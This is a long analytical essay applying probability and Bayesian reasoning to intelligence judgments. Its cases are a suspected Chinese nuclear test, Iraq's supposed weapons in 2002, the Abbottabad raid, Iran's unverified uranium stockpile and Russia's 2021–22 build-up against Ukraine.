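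Earthquakes have caused false alarms before. In 1997 the CIA at first mistook one for a Russian nuclear test, PISM notes. In late 2024, two in northern Iran led to claims on social media of secret Iranian tests, which Floyd rejected, according to Rudaw. The American accusation also came a few months after President Trump announced that the United States would resume testing, and DiNanno mentioned that decision just before accusing China. China's denial is not evidence either way, because China would deny a test whether or not it had carried one out.

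The most important unknown is how American officials came to focus on that minute. Kitov's 30 events in three days are about ten a day over the whole search area or, if spread evenly, about one a day within 150 km of the test site. The true rate near Lop Nur is probably lower, because Kitov's events were mostly at places with known activity. Even so, a search through years of recordings would probably find some signals that resemble explosions. A signal at 09:18 on 22 June would be much stronger evidence of a test if a spy or an intercepted message had already pointed to that time. RBC-Ukraine's *Nuclear weapons of new generation* (2026) reports that unnamed sources told CNN that US intelligence had concluded that China had carried out a test, but Yeaw declined to say whether there was any evidence beyond the seismic data.

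### What would settle it

Nobody has published decisive new evidence since March 2026. Rombach's paper, from August, reinterprets the same signal. On 30 September the United States set off a chemical explosion in a Nevada tunnel to improve its ability to detect decoupled (muffled) tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). It was part of a series comparing explosions packed against rock with muffled ones. The series can't show what happened in China, but it could narrow the uncertainty in the muffling factors in the table above, at least for rock like Nevada's, and show whether muffling changes the ratio of wave types.

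China could probably determine whether the event was an earthquake. The China Earthquake Administration runs a large network of seismometers, most of them closed to foreigners, and Paul Richards, a geophysicist at Columbia University, told Stone that Chinese seismologists surely have the relevant recordings. Data from several stations close to the event would locate it far more precisely and show whether it sent out waves evenly in all directions. The recordings would refute the allegation if they showed an earthquake, but evidence of an explosion would not show that it was nuclear.

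Radioactive gas would be much better evidence, but it had to be collected at the time. Inspectors usually look for xenon-133, which loses half its radioactivity every five days, and argon-37, which takes 35 days. After more than six years, neither would be measurable. The United States has aircraft that collect air samples for this purpose, so it may hold evidence from June 2020. Stone lists other evidence the United States might have, such as photographs of a containment vessel before workers installed it or intercepted conversations between Chinese scientists.

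The treaty allows on-site inspections, but only once it is in force. That requires nine more countries to ratify it, including China and the United States. Inspectors would look for a hidden cavity by measuring gravity and electrical resistance at the surface and by sending vibrations through the ground. The CTBTO planned to practise with such instruments in Namibia in 2026. If inspectors found a cavity, they could drill into it to look for caesium-137, which has a half-life of 30 years and would still be there if the explosion was nuclear. They would also have to show that the caesium did not come from one of China's earlier declared tests.

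Inspectors would also need to know where to look. The treaty limits an inspection to 1,000 square kilometres and 50 km across in any direction, so a single inspection couldn't cover both of the CTBTO's locations, let alone the test site. Finding nothing in one such area would be convincing only if better seismic data had already placed the event there.

Even after a full investigation, people might still argue about a very small test. Rodgers and Bermudez say the treaty doesn't define a nuclear explosion, while Liang says the countries that negotiated it all understood it to ban any self-sustaining chain reaction. A safety experiment could also start such a reaction by accident. In 1957 an American safety test, Coulomb-C, unexpectedly produced a yield of 500 tonnes.

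## Iraq's weapons in 2002 and bin Laden's house in 2011

Outsiders may never learn what happened at Lop Nur in June 2020, but US forces did find out whether Iraq had banned weapons in 2002 and whether Osama bin Laden was living in a walled house in Pakistan in 2011. US intelligence agencies were wrong about Iraq's weapons despite being nearly certain, while they disagreed widely about whether bin Laden was living in the house, which he was.

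### The October 2002 estimate

In September 2002, as Congress debated military action against Iraq, several senators asked for a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint judgment by all the US intelligence agencies. According to *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of a later Senate inquiry, the agencies had never produced an estimate devoted to Iraq's weapons programmes. They finished this one in October. The U.S. Intelligence Community's *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002) state that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and, in the view of most agencies, was rebuilding its nuclear programme.

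After the invasion of March 2003, the Iraq Survey Group searched the country. The WMD Commission, a presidential panel led by Charles Robb and Laurence Silberman, then compared the group's findings with the agencies' judgments. The table summarises this comparison from the commission's *Case Study* of Iraq.

| Subject | Judgment in October 2002 | Main evidence | Findings after the invasion |
|---|---|---|---|
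| Nuclear | Iraq was rebuilding its programme and would probably have a weapon within the decade | Orders for aluminium tubes | No attempt to rebuild after 1991 |
| Biological | Iraq had weapons, and mobile plants to make more | An Iraqi source codenamed Curveball | No mobile plants, and no stocks since about 1992 |
| Chemical | Iraq probably had 100 to 500 tonnes and was making more | Missing records and satellite images of lorries | Iraq destroyed its undeclared stock in 1991, and only some old munitions remained |
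| Missiles | Iraq had missiles that broke the UN range limit, and up to a few dozen hidden Scuds | Missile tests, and missing records for the Scuds | The shorter-range missiles existed, but the Scuds did not |

### Aluminium tubes

In March 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy tubes made of a high-strength aluminium alloy. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) concluded they were for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. The Energy Department, which has the government's main nuclear experts, thought they were more likely to be for 81-millimetre rockets. The State Department's intelligence bureau agreed.

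Every agency accepted that the tubes could be used in centrifuges. The more useful question was how likely Iraq was to order them if it had a nuclear programme, compared with if it did not. Iraq had told inspectors in 1996 that it made rockets from tubes of the same alloy and dimensions. The tubes were also poorly suited to centrifuges. Iraq's best prototype centrifuge from before 1991 could enrich uranium four to five times as fast as one made from the tubes, and Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 of the slower centrifuges to produce enough uranium for one bomb a year.

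Iraq was making rockets whether or not it had a secret nuclear programme. Suppose the rocket engineers had a 50% chance of ordering tubes like these, and a nuclear programme would have added a separate 5% chance of the same order. The probability of the order was then 50% without a nuclear programme and 52.5% with one, a likelihood ratio of 1.05. On these assumptions, an analyst who had put the chance of a nuclear programme at 30% should have raised it only to 31%, whereas the CIA called the tubes "compelling evidence".

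The CIA became more confident when the army's specialists in conventional weapons said the tubes were very unlikely to be for rockets. The army's rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of Iraq's rocket. A CIA officer suggested finding the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, but the agency declined because it had already judged that the tubes were for centrifuges.

Despite its doubts about the tubes, the Energy Department agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. It relied partly on reports, based on forged documents, that Iraq was seeking uranium from Niger. One document gave the date of a meeting as Wednesday, 7 July 2000, but that day was a Friday. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, recognised the forgeries as soon as it examined them.

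### Curveball

Curveball was an Iraqi chemical engineer who had sought asylum abroad. A foreign intelligence service questioned him and passed on his statements but would not let Americans interview him. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the DIA circulated almost 100 of his reports about mobile plants for making biological weapons. The estimate attributed its judgment to several sources, but the three other sources had provided only one report each.

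A hundred reports from one person are little better evidence than one report if the person may be lying. Suppose there was a 30% chance that Curveball was inventing his story, and that otherwise he would have described mobile weapons plants if and only if they existed. He was then certain to describe them if they existed and had a 30% chance of describing them if they did not, a ratio of 3.3. His account would raise the probability that the plants existed from, say, 30% to 59%, and further reports from him would not raise it much more unless someone could check them. The agencies said they had "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons.

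The supporting sources were also weak. The DIA had declared one a fabricator in May 2002 but had not withdrawn his report, so analysts used it again in the October estimate. Another took back his story in 2003.

Satellite images from 2001 also contradicted Curveball, showing a wall across the route he said the mobile plants took. Analysts suggested that the Iraqis might have put up a temporary wall to deceive the satellites. A CIA division chief later recalled a representative of the foreign service warning him in autumn 2002 that Curveball might be a fabricator. Secretary of State Colin Powell had not heard these doubts when he used Curveball's story in a speech to the UN in February 2003.

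CIA officers did not question Curveball until March 2004, and he could not explain the wall. He had also claimed he was present at a fatal accident in Iraq in 1998, but according to travel records he was abroad at the time.

### Missing records and tanker lorries

The agencies' estimate of 100 to 500 tonnes of chemical weapons started from gaps between what Iraq said it had done with its old weapons and what UN inspectors could confirm. Iraq had destroyed its undeclared weapons in 1991 without telling the inspectors. Secretly destroying weapons leaves much the same gaps in the records as hiding them, so the gaps were weak evidence of a stockpile.

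Analysts concluded that Iraq was making new chemical weapons based mostly on satellite images of tanker lorries at ammunition depots. Iraq had used such lorries to move chemical weapons in the 1980s. The analysts inferred that the lorries were carrying chemical weapons, that their number showed the army already had such weapons, and that the army could have them only if production had restarted. If each of these three steps had a 70% chance of being right, given the ones before it, the chance that all three were right was only 34%. The WMD Commission calls building one inference on another "layering", and criticises the agencies for failing to carry the uncertainty of each step into the next.

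The apparent increase in lorries may also have come from increased satellite coverage. The United States expanded its coverage of suspect sites in March 2002, the same month analysts began to notice more activity. Suppose a satellite photographs a depot 10 times and tankers appear in 2 of the images, then it photographs the depot 30 times and they appear in 6. The count has tripled, but the share of images with tankers is unchanged. After the war, imagery analysts concluded that the activity at one of the most suspicious sites was ordinary maintenance and supply.

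Errors on one subject also led to errors on another. A senior chemical weapons analyst told the commission that he and his colleagues had been coming to think Iraq did not have much of a chemical weapons programme. Curveball's reports changed their minds, because they reasoned that a country hiding biological weapons was probably hiding chemical ones too.

### Reading silence as concealment

The commission blames analysts for letting a suspicion become a presumption, so that they demanded proof that Iraq had no weapons and explained away missing or contrary evidence as the result of Iraqi deception. It does not blame them for suspecting Iraq, which had used chemical weapons and lied to inspectors.

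The CIA made this error in a memorandum on the mobile plants. UNSCOM, the UN inspectorate that worked in Iraq from 1991 to 1998, had looked for the plants and found none. The CIA concluded that "years of fruitless searches by UNSCOM indicate they are well hidden". A search that finds nothing can make it more likely that the plants are well hidden if they exist, but it can also make it less likely that they exist.

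Suppose analysts thought there was a 60% chance that the plants existed and that, if they did, they were equally likely to be easy to find (a 70% chance of detection) or well hidden (10%). If a search then finds nothing, the chance that any existing plants are well hidden rises from 50% to 75%, but the chance that there are any plants falls from 60% to 47%. The memorandum contains only the first conclusion.

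Analysts made a similar mistake with Iraq's claim that the tubes were for rockets, which the CIA called a probable cover story. Iraq would have said this whether or not it was true, so the claim should not have changed the probability that the tubes were for rockets. Intelligence officers also dismissed human sources who said that Iraq had no banned weapons, treating them as part of the deception. The agencies even judged with high confidence that they were failing to detect parts of Iraq's programmes, a judgment that no failed search could count against.

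Iraq's obstruction of inspectors was better evidence, but analysts overestimated its strength. Suppose they began with a 50% probability that Iraq had banned weapons, and thought a government with such weapons had a 95% chance of obstructing inspectors and one without them a 10% chance. Obstruction would then raise the probability to 90%. If a government without such weapons instead had a 70% chance of obstructing inspectors, the probability would rise only to 58%.

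Saddam Hussein had a reason to obstruct inspectors even though he had no weapons of mass destruction to hide. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that he feared effective inspections would reveal Iraq's weakness to Iran. Before the war, one source had told the agencies something close to this. Even Saddam's own generals were surprised when he told them in late 2002 that Iraq had no such weapons. In 12 years the agencies had not produced a single analysis of the possibility that he had destroyed them.

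### The surprise of 1991

The agencies had made the opposite mistake before the Gulf War. In November 1990 they judged that Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon before the late 1990s, because they had not detected a coordinated programme. After the war they discovered a large programme that was much closer to a bomb than they had thought. They had also estimated that Iraq might have made up to 1,000 litres of biological agents, but in 1995 Iraq admitted to making 30,165 litres.

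The IAEA had missed the nuclear programme too. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, explains that its inspections then focused on sites that governments declared, so they were poorly suited to finding secret ones. According to Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, the programme's discovery led to the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors broader access in countries that accept it.

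Analysts were right to conclude from 1991 that their detection rate had been low and that finding nothing was therefore only slight evidence against a programme, but it was still not evidence for one.

The detection rate also rose while inspectors worked in Iraq, which they did for most of the 1990s. Programmes as large as those of 1990 would have been much harder to hide from them, and in 1995 they confronted the government over imports of material for growing bacteria that far exceeded any civilian need. The rate fell again when the inspectors left in 1998, after which the CIA had no sources of its own inside Iraq reporting on the weapons programmes. A search that found nothing in 1997 therefore deserved more weight than one that found nothing in 2001.

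Better reasoning might still not have produced the right answer. The commission accepted that even a spy close to Saddam might have left doubts, but said the agencies should have been "less wrong" and more open about what they did not know. It found no evidence that political pressure changed the analysts' judgments. On these facts, an analyst could reasonably have thought that Iraq probably kept some chemical weapons, but not that it almost certainly did.

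### The house in Abbottabad

In August 2010 the CIA followed a man it believed was bin Laden's courier to a large house in Abbottabad, a Pakistani garrison town. After the raid, American officials explained why the house had looked suspicious. Its walls were 12 to 18 feet high and topped with barbed wire, it had no telephone or internet connection, and the residents burned their rubbish while their neighbours put theirs out for collection. A third family lived there besides those of the courier and his brother, and its size and makeup matched the family analysts expected to be with bin Laden.

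Nobody had a photograph of bin Laden at the house. Satellite images showed a man who walked in the courtyard and never left the compound, but they did not show his face. The CIA arranged a vaccination campaign in the town, but it failed to get DNA from the children in the house.

Unlike the analysts who studied Iraq, the CIA could see that someone was hiding. But a drug trafficker or another al-Qaeda leader might also build high walls and burn rubbish, so those clues did little to show that the person was bin Laden. The case for him in particular depended more on the courier and the third family.

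Two captured al-Qaeda leaders had played down the courier or denied knowing him, although other prisoners had said he was close to bin Laden. CIA officers took this as further evidence that he was important. Their inference resembles the argument about Iraq's cover story but is stronger, because a prisoner has little reason to deny knowing an unimportant colleague. A denial was therefore more likely if the courier was important, whereas Iraq had good reason to say its tubes were for rockets whether or not they were.

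### From a range to a decision

In spring 2011, officials gave President Obama very different probabilities that bin Laden was living in the Abbottabad house. Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser, in a 2015 article in Intelligence and National Security, put the range at 30% or 40% to 95%. In The Finish (2012), Mark Bowden reports that the leader of the CIA team put the probability at 95% and Michael Morell, the agency's deputy director, put it at 60%. Morell told Obama that the circumstantial case that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction had been stronger than the case that bin Laden was in Abbottabad. Obama concluded that the odds were about fifty-fifty, and later complained to Bowden that the numbers "disguised uncertainty".

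Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that a range of probabilities can always be reduced to a single number. A president who hears 95%, 80%, 60% and 40%, and trusts the four advisers equally, should act as if the probability were their average, about 69%, without having to decide which adviser is right. A president who trusts the first adviser half as much as each of the others should use 65%. An average of independent estimates is often too cautious, which is why the tournament teams pushed theirs away from 50%. There was less reason to do that here because the advisers were mostly judging the same evidence.

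A single probability is useful because a president can compare it with the break-even point, the probability above which a raid is worthwhile. If a failed raid would do as much harm as a successful one would do good, the break-even point is 50%. If it would do twice as much harm, the break-even point is 67%. At 69%, the president should order the raid in both cases. At 50%, the decision is evenly balanced in the first case, and in the second the president should clearly not order the raid. The disagreement among advisers would matter only if it moved the combined figure across the break-even point.

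### Likelihood and confidence

Agencies often attach two labels to a judgment, one for how likely it is to be true and one for how confident they are in it. *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) describes how the DIA tried this in January 1976. Analysts gave a percentage for the chance that a judgment was right and a letter, A, B or C, for their confidence in the sources. The agency asked 750 readers for their views, and 128 replied. Most of them liked the percentages but few liked the letters, and in July the DIA dropped the letters and kept the percentages.

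The two labels are easy to confuse. In the 2002 estimate, "high confidence" could mean that a judgment was very likely to be true or that the evidence for it was good. Neither was true of the judgment on Iraq's biological weapons. The public also saw less of the uncertainty than officials did. The classified judgments open with "We judge that", but the public version, the CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), states that Iraq "has continued" its programmes. The Parliament of Australia's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* marks every phrase that the public version left out.

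Friedman and Zeckhauser more usefully define confidence as how far a probability might move if new information arrived. Suppose two analysts both say 65%, but one expects another month of surveillance to raise the figure to 95% or lower it to 20%, while the other expects to learn nothing more. The first analyst has a reason to wait, if the target is likely to stay put and the secret is unlikely to leak, while the second has a reason to decide now. Both give the same odds for a raid today, so confidence affects when to act more than whether the odds are good enough.

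### What the raid's success proves

US forces raided the house on 2 May 2011 and killed bin Laden. On the Brier score, where lower is better, the 95% estimate scores 0.0025 and a 40% estimate scores 0.36. This is only weak evidence that the higher estimate was better, because it rests on one result. The outcome was 2.4 times as likely on the 95% estimate as on the 40% estimate. If two analysts who gave these estimates had seemed equally reliable beforehand, and one of the estimates was right, the outcome raises the chance that the first analyst was the better judge from 50% to about 70%. With estimates of 80% and 60%, that chance would rise only to 57%.

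Bin Laden either was or was not in the house, so the probability described the analysts' evidence. If the target had been in 60 of 100 houses with evidence this strong, 60% would have been the best estimate, even though a raid on one of them would have succeeded more often than not. Iraq shows the danger of judging analysts by a single success. An analyst who said 95% for both Iraq's weapons and Abbottabad would have an average Brier score of 0.45, compared with 0.26 for one who said 60% for both (lower is better).

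Whether Obama was wise to order the raid depends on what he knew beforehand and how bad a failure would have been, not on whether it succeeded. A raid with fifty-fifty odds can be a good decision even if bin Laden turns out not to be there.

### Iran's uranium since June 2025

The IAEA now faces a similar question in Iran. Israel began attacking Iran on 13 June 2025. The United States joined the attacks, which lasted 12 days, and Iran stopped letting inspectors into its main nuclear sites. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60% when the attacks began. By the agency's rule of thumb, that would be enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. As of its report of 1 September 2026, the IAEA could not establish the stockpile's current size, composition or location, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile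 Remains Unverified* (2026).

The IAEA's latest report, dated 13 November 2026, describes no improvement. Inspectors have not returned to any of the sites bombed in 2025, and the IAEA is "increasingly concerned" about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared last year but has never let the agency inspect (Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026)). The agency does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material (The Jerusalem Post's *UN nuclear watchdog raises alarm over uninspected Iran uranium enrichment plant*). A second war, which began on 28 February 2026, further damaged nuclear sites (Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*).

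The estimate from June 2025 is almost 18 months old, and the location it gives is more likely to be out of date than the amount. Uranium hardly decays, so the amount would have changed only if Iran enriched or diluted it or if bombing scattered it, but Iran could move the stockpile in one night. If there were a 1% chance each month that Iran had moved it unseen, the chance that it was still in its original place after 18 months would be 83%. At 3% a month it would be 58%, and at 5% it would be 40%. Nobody outside Iran knows the actual rate, and it was probably highest just before and after the attacks.

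While inspectors had access, they could use seals and cameras to check that nobody had moved material between visits, so a measurement stayed reliable for longer than it would have on its own. Allison and Herzog explain that assembling a weapon can be done in a small laboratory and is hard to detect, so monitoring has long concentrated on the material for bombs. Without a current count of that material, the IAEA has lost one of its best early warnings.

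Iran's refusal to admit inspectors is weak evidence about what it has done with the uranium. Iran told the IAEA in November that talks on monitoring could not go ahead while the United States was threatening to attack it, according to Naharnet's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*. A government building a bomb would refuse inspections, but one with nothing to hide might also refuse, for fear that inspectors' findings would help an attacker choose targets.

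If inspectors return to Iran, they may have the same problem they had with Iraq's missing records. If they find 380 kilograms of uranium and cannot account for the other 61, Iran might have hidden it, or it might lie under rubble. Suppose analysts had put the chance of hidden uranium at 20%, and thought a shortfall was 90% likely if Iran had hidden some and 60% likely if it had hidden none, because of the bombing. The shortfall would then raise the chance of hidden uranium only to 27%, and analysts would learn more from digging out the rubble.

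## Russia's preparations to invade Ukraine, 2021–22

In late 2021 the United States told its allies that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine. Several remembered the estimate on Iraq and were doubtful. This time the US intelligence agencies were right, and Russia attacked on 24 February 2022. But American officials also expected Kyiv, the Ukrainian capital, to fall within days, and it never fell.

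People usually asked only whether Russia would invade, which combined three questions. The first was whether Russia was preparing an invasion, and many Russian soldiers and officials were already involved in the preparations. The second was whether President Vladimir Putin had decided to go ahead. At most a handful of people knew the answer, and for some of the time he may not have made a decision. Both questions were about the present and called for nowcasts. The third, what would happen if Russia invaded, called for a forecast.

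### The build-up

*Out of the Shadows* (Jones, 2026), a study for the US Army War College, traces what American officials learned and when. It relies on Western press reports and officials' recollections, including a February 2026 Guardian investigation into how the CIA and its British counterpart, MI6, obtained Russia's plans. The table lists the main evidence by date.

| Date | Evidence |
|---|---|
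| April 2021 | Tens of thousands of Russian troops moved towards Ukraine. Russia called this a surprise check and then announced a withdrawal |
| September 2021 | Russia's yearly exercise, held with Belarus, was larger than usual |
| October 2021 | Intercepted messages, human sources and satellite images pointed to an attack on several fronts, and troops were stockpiling munitions and food |
| 3 December 2021 | The Washington Post published declassified US intelligence that Russia was planning an offensive with up to 175,000 troops |
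| 12 January 2022 | The CIA's director, William Burns, told Ukraine's President Volodymyr Zelensky that Russia meant to seize Hostomel airport, near Kyiv |
| 28 January 2022 | The United States disclosed that Russia was building field hospitals and storing blood near the border |
| 3 February 2022 | The United States said Russia planned a fake video of Ukrainian atrocities as a pretext, and Britain's own analysis agreed |
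| 16 February 2022 | Russia said it was withdrawing units, but US officials said about 7,000 more troops had arrived |
| 21 February 2022 | Putin recognised two breakaway regions of Ukraine as independent |

American spies had penetrated Russia's political leadership, intelligence services and armed forces, according to Espreso's *Five takeaways from The Post's examination of the road to war* (2022). Troop counts were less exact, and in early December the United States counted 70,000 Russian troops near the border while Ukraine counted more than 90,000, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will Russia invade Ukraine by December 31, 2022?* (2021). By 6 February the American figure was 110,000, about 70% of the force Russia would need for a full-scale invasion (Malay Mail, 2022). Outsiders could check the build-up in commercial satellite images and social media videos, so few people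 disputed that it was real.

Putin's decision was much harder to establish. Burns met Russian leaders in Moscow in early November and spoke to Putin by telephone. He later recalled that he left believing Putin had already decided to attack. On 11 February, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that Russia had "all the forces it needs" for a major military action (The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. ramps up Ukraine warning, says Russia may invade any day* (2022)), but the White House still did not know whether Putin had decided to use them (WHYY's *U.S. ramps up Ukraine warning, says Russia may invade in days* (2022)). Burns may have judged Putin correctly without having evidence that officials could cite. He may also have remembered being more certain than he was, as people often do when they turn out to be right.

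On 18 February President Biden said he was convinced that Putin had decided to invade, Michigan Public reported. By then the United States had intelligence that Russian commanders had received orders to invade, according to RUSI's *Ukraine and Intelligence Prebuttal*. The invasion showed that Putin did decide to invade, but nobody outside his circle can say when.

### Signs that a bluff would not need

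A warning list is a set of indicators that analysts write down before a crisis. They work out what an attacker would have to do, such as moving fuel forward or cancelling leave, and find out how often each happens in normal times. Then they watch for departures from normal.

There were three main explanations for what analysts saw in 2021. Russia might have been preparing to attack Ukraine, holding an exercise, as it claimed, or making a threat to win concessions from NATO. Tanks do little to distinguish a threat from an attack, because a threat works only if the other side sees them. Analysts learn more from expensive preparations that an attacker needs and a bluffer could skip. For example, stored red blood cells keep for only about six weeks, so an army that moves blood to field hospitals must soon use it or throw it away.

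Military funding is another sign of this kind. Avril Haines, the US director of national intelligence, later pointed to sharp increases in Russian funding for military contingency operations and reserve forces while the pandemic response was short of money. Hot Air's *U.S. struggled to convince allies, and Zelensky, of risk of Ukraine invasion* (2022) quotes her remark from a Washington Post investigation.

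Secret plans are also evidence that a threat is real. A government that is bluffing wants people to notice the threat, so it has little reason to hide a plan to seize a particular airport. Such a plan is not proof, because armies plan for many wars they never fight.

In the table's invented example, an analyst starts by giving an attack a 20% chance, a threat 50% and an exercise 30%. Each row shows how likely a sign would be under each explanation. The last column gives the probability of an attack after counting that sign and the ones above it.

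| Sign | If an attack | If a threat | If an exercise | Probability of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 troops near the border for months | 90% | 90% | 10% | 27% |
| Field hospitals stocked with blood | 90% | 30% | 5% | 54% |
| Secret plans to capture the capital | 80% | 20% | 10% | 83% |

The troops make an exercise unlikely, and the other two signs distinguish an attack from a threat. American officials also saw a large force near Ukraine in April 2021, but according to Jones the evidence then pointed to intimidation, and no attack followed.

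The 83% figure is probably too high even on these assumptions, because the calculation treats the signs as independent. A bluffer thorough enough to pay for blood supplies might well prepare convincing plans too.

The absence of expected signs is also evidence. In February 2022, American analysts were puzzled to find that Russian field commanders had not received the war plans and that troops did not know they were probably about to fight. This would be normal if Russia were bluffing, but it could also happen if Putin trusted very few people with his plan to invade.

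### Operation RYaN

In the 1980s the Soviet Union ran a warning list that produced false alarms. KGB head Yuri Andropov launched Operation RYaN, named from the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack", in May 1981 to detect preparations for a surprise American nuclear attack. Schaefer, Jones and Fischer's *Forecasting Nuclear War* presents documents from the Stasi, the East German security service, which worked on the project with the KGB. By 1986 the list had 292 indicators, and the East Germans reported that they could cover 226 of them to some degree.

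The KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984) lists some signs that would have been strong evidence, such as crews loading nuclear bombs onto aircraft that were not normally on alert. It also lists an unusual number of official cars parked at the White House, officials working on Sundays, and guests leaving receptions early. The KGB had no agents who could learn of a decision to attack, so it relied on what its officers could see from outside. American officials in 2021 had both inside information and evidence visible from outside.

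Many of the visible signs regularly appear for ordinary reasons. Soviet officers, for example, had to check how much blood Western blood banks held, which varies with donations and operations. By contrast, an army seldom moves blood to field hospitals on a border. If each of 226 signs had a 5% chance of appearing in a quiet month, an average of about 11 would appear in such a month. A large NATO exercise would produce many at once, because it is practice for war. Yet the KGB and the Stasi do not seem to have ranked or weighted the signs, and Schaefer and colleagues found no rule for how many would indicate an attack.

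Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer secretly working for Britain, said that officers abroad had to report alarming signs even if they doubted them. Moscow then grew alarmed at the reports it had asked for and demanded more of them.

Suppose an officer watches ten signs, each with a 70% chance of appearing before an attack and a 10% chance otherwise, and two of them appear. Each of those two is seven times as likely to appear if an attack is coming, so together they multiply the odds of an attack by 49. Each of the other eight is three times as likely to be absent if no attack is coming, so together they divide the odds by 6,561. All ten signs together divide the odds by about 134, but a reader given only the two that appeared would multiply them by 49. Real signs are not independent, so both figures are exaggerated, but the shorter report would still raise the reader's estimate when the full set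 of signs should lower it.

In November 1983 NATO held an exercise called Able Archer 83, in which officers practised the release of nuclear weapons. Gordievsky recalled that Moscow sent its officers in Western Europe urgent telegrams about an alert at American bases. The telegrams implied that a countdown to a nuclear strike might have begun, but there was no such alert.

Historians disagree about how dangerous this was. The Wilson Center's *Crying Wolf?* contrasts a 1984 US intelligence report, which treated the Soviet alarm as propaganda, with a 1990 review in which a presidential advisory board judged the fear genuine. The historian Simon Miles argues that the alert of Warsaw Pact forces often linked to the exercise ended before the exercise began. Soviet documents from the National Security Archive (2018) support Gordievsky's description of RYaN and show that worries about war reached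 the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee. The monthly RYaN reports in the Stasi files begin only in August 1986, so they can't show what officers reported during the exercise.

In August 1984 a senior KGB officer told the Stasi that RYaN's indicators had to be more precise, and warned of the danger of being deceived by them. The operation continued for years anyway, and the last KGB chairman said it had amounted to regular reports that no country was planning to drop nuclear bombs in the next few days.

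### Why allies disagreed

Haines briefed NATO's ambassadors on the Russian build-up in mid-November 2021. The British, Canadian and Baltic ambassadors accepted her assessment, but French and German officials did not. They pointed out that Russia would struggle to occupy Ukraine with the forces it had assembled. Other officials thought Russia was holding an exercise, applying pressure or planning a limited operation, and some feared that a strong NATO response would provoke the attack it was meant to prevent.

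Allies also had reasons to distrust American judgment. According to the Washington Post account quoted in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *The Road to War* (2022), some were thinking of Iraq and of Afghanistan, where only months earlier Washington had vastly overestimated how long the government would last. The United States also held back much of its raw intelligence to protect its sources, so although everyone could see the troops, the allies had to take on trust much of the evidence that best distinguished an attack from a threat.

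These differences are enough to explain the disagreement. Suppose a second analyst agrees with every percentage in the table but starts by giving an attack a 5% chance, a threat 65% and an exercise 30%. The evidence of the troops and the hospitals raises this analyst's probability of an attack to 19%. If the analyst also thinks there is a 50% chance that the reports of secret plans are a mistake American agencies would have made about any large build-up, the final probability is 26%. The first analyst's is 83%, although neither has reasoned badly.

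French and German sceptics were right that Russia had too few troops to occupy Ukraine, but this would have deterred Putin only if he knew it. American intelligence indicated that Russia believed it could take Kyiv in 72 hours. The sceptics predicted more accurately than the Americans how an invasion would go, and this led them to wrongly conclude that Putin would not invade. The Americans expected a quick Russian victory, so they could easily see why Putin might want a war.

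Ukrainian leaders had seen Russian troops come and go since 2014, and the defence ministry described the new build-up as a continuation of the same pressure. Zelensky thought the American warnings lacked detail, and asked why the United States had not sent more advanced weapons earlier if the danger was urgent. He also feared that talk of war would cause economic panic and that a full mobilisation would let Putin accuse Ukraine of provoking a fight.

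The last two are reasons not to mobilise rather than reasons to think an attack unlikely, so Zelensky's public calm is weak evidence of what he believed. Ukrainian officials also disagreed with one another. On 20 November Kyrylo Budanov, the head of military intelligence, said that Russia would attack in January or February.

NATO members eventually agreed to plan for a Russian invasion without agreeing on whether it would happen. If an invasion that caught them unprepared would do ten times as much harm as unnecessary planning, planning was worthwhile at any probability of invasion above 10%, so both imaginary analysts, at 26% and 83%, should have voted for it.

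### What public forecasters said

Forecasters without access to secret information also followed the crisis. *Ukraine Conflict* (Metaculus, 2022) reports that the combined probability on Metaculus that Russia would invade Ukraine in 2022 rose steadily. The Brier scores in the table assume that each forecast was final, and lower scores are better.

| Date | Probability of an invasion | Brier score |
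|---|---|---|
| 12 December | 35% | 0.42 |
| 18 January | 52% | 0.23 |
| 12 February | 65% | 0.12 |
| 19 February | 75% | 0.06 |
| 22 February | 89% | 0.01 |

The odds rose by a factor of 1.7 between 18 January and 12 February, and by a factor of 4.4 over the next ten days. Russia had assembled most of its force by early February, so much of the later rise probably came from evidence about Putin's decision, such as Biden's statement on 18 February and Putin's recognition of the breakaway regions.

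The RAND Forecasting Initiative, which asked 174 people a similar question, also ended at 89%, though that figure may include forecasts made after the attack began. Probabilities on betting sites were lower. At one point before the invasion, they were 47% on Futuur and 22% on Insight Prediction, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 3/21/22* (2022) reports that Insight Prediction had reached 78% on the eve of the attack and that its operator later apologised for the inaccuracy. The difference on that last day was small, with Brier scores of 0.05 for Insight Prediction and 0.01 for Metaculus.

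On 10 February American agencies told the White House that the attack would probably come around 16 or 17 February. When those dates passed without an attack, critics accused Washington of raising a false alarm. A missed date should lower the probability of an attack, but not by much. Suppose an analyst thinks an attack is 80% likely and, if it comes, has a 30% chance of coming on the predicted days. If those days pass without an attack, the probability falls only to 74%. The Metaculus forecast rose that week because other evidence made an attack look more likely.

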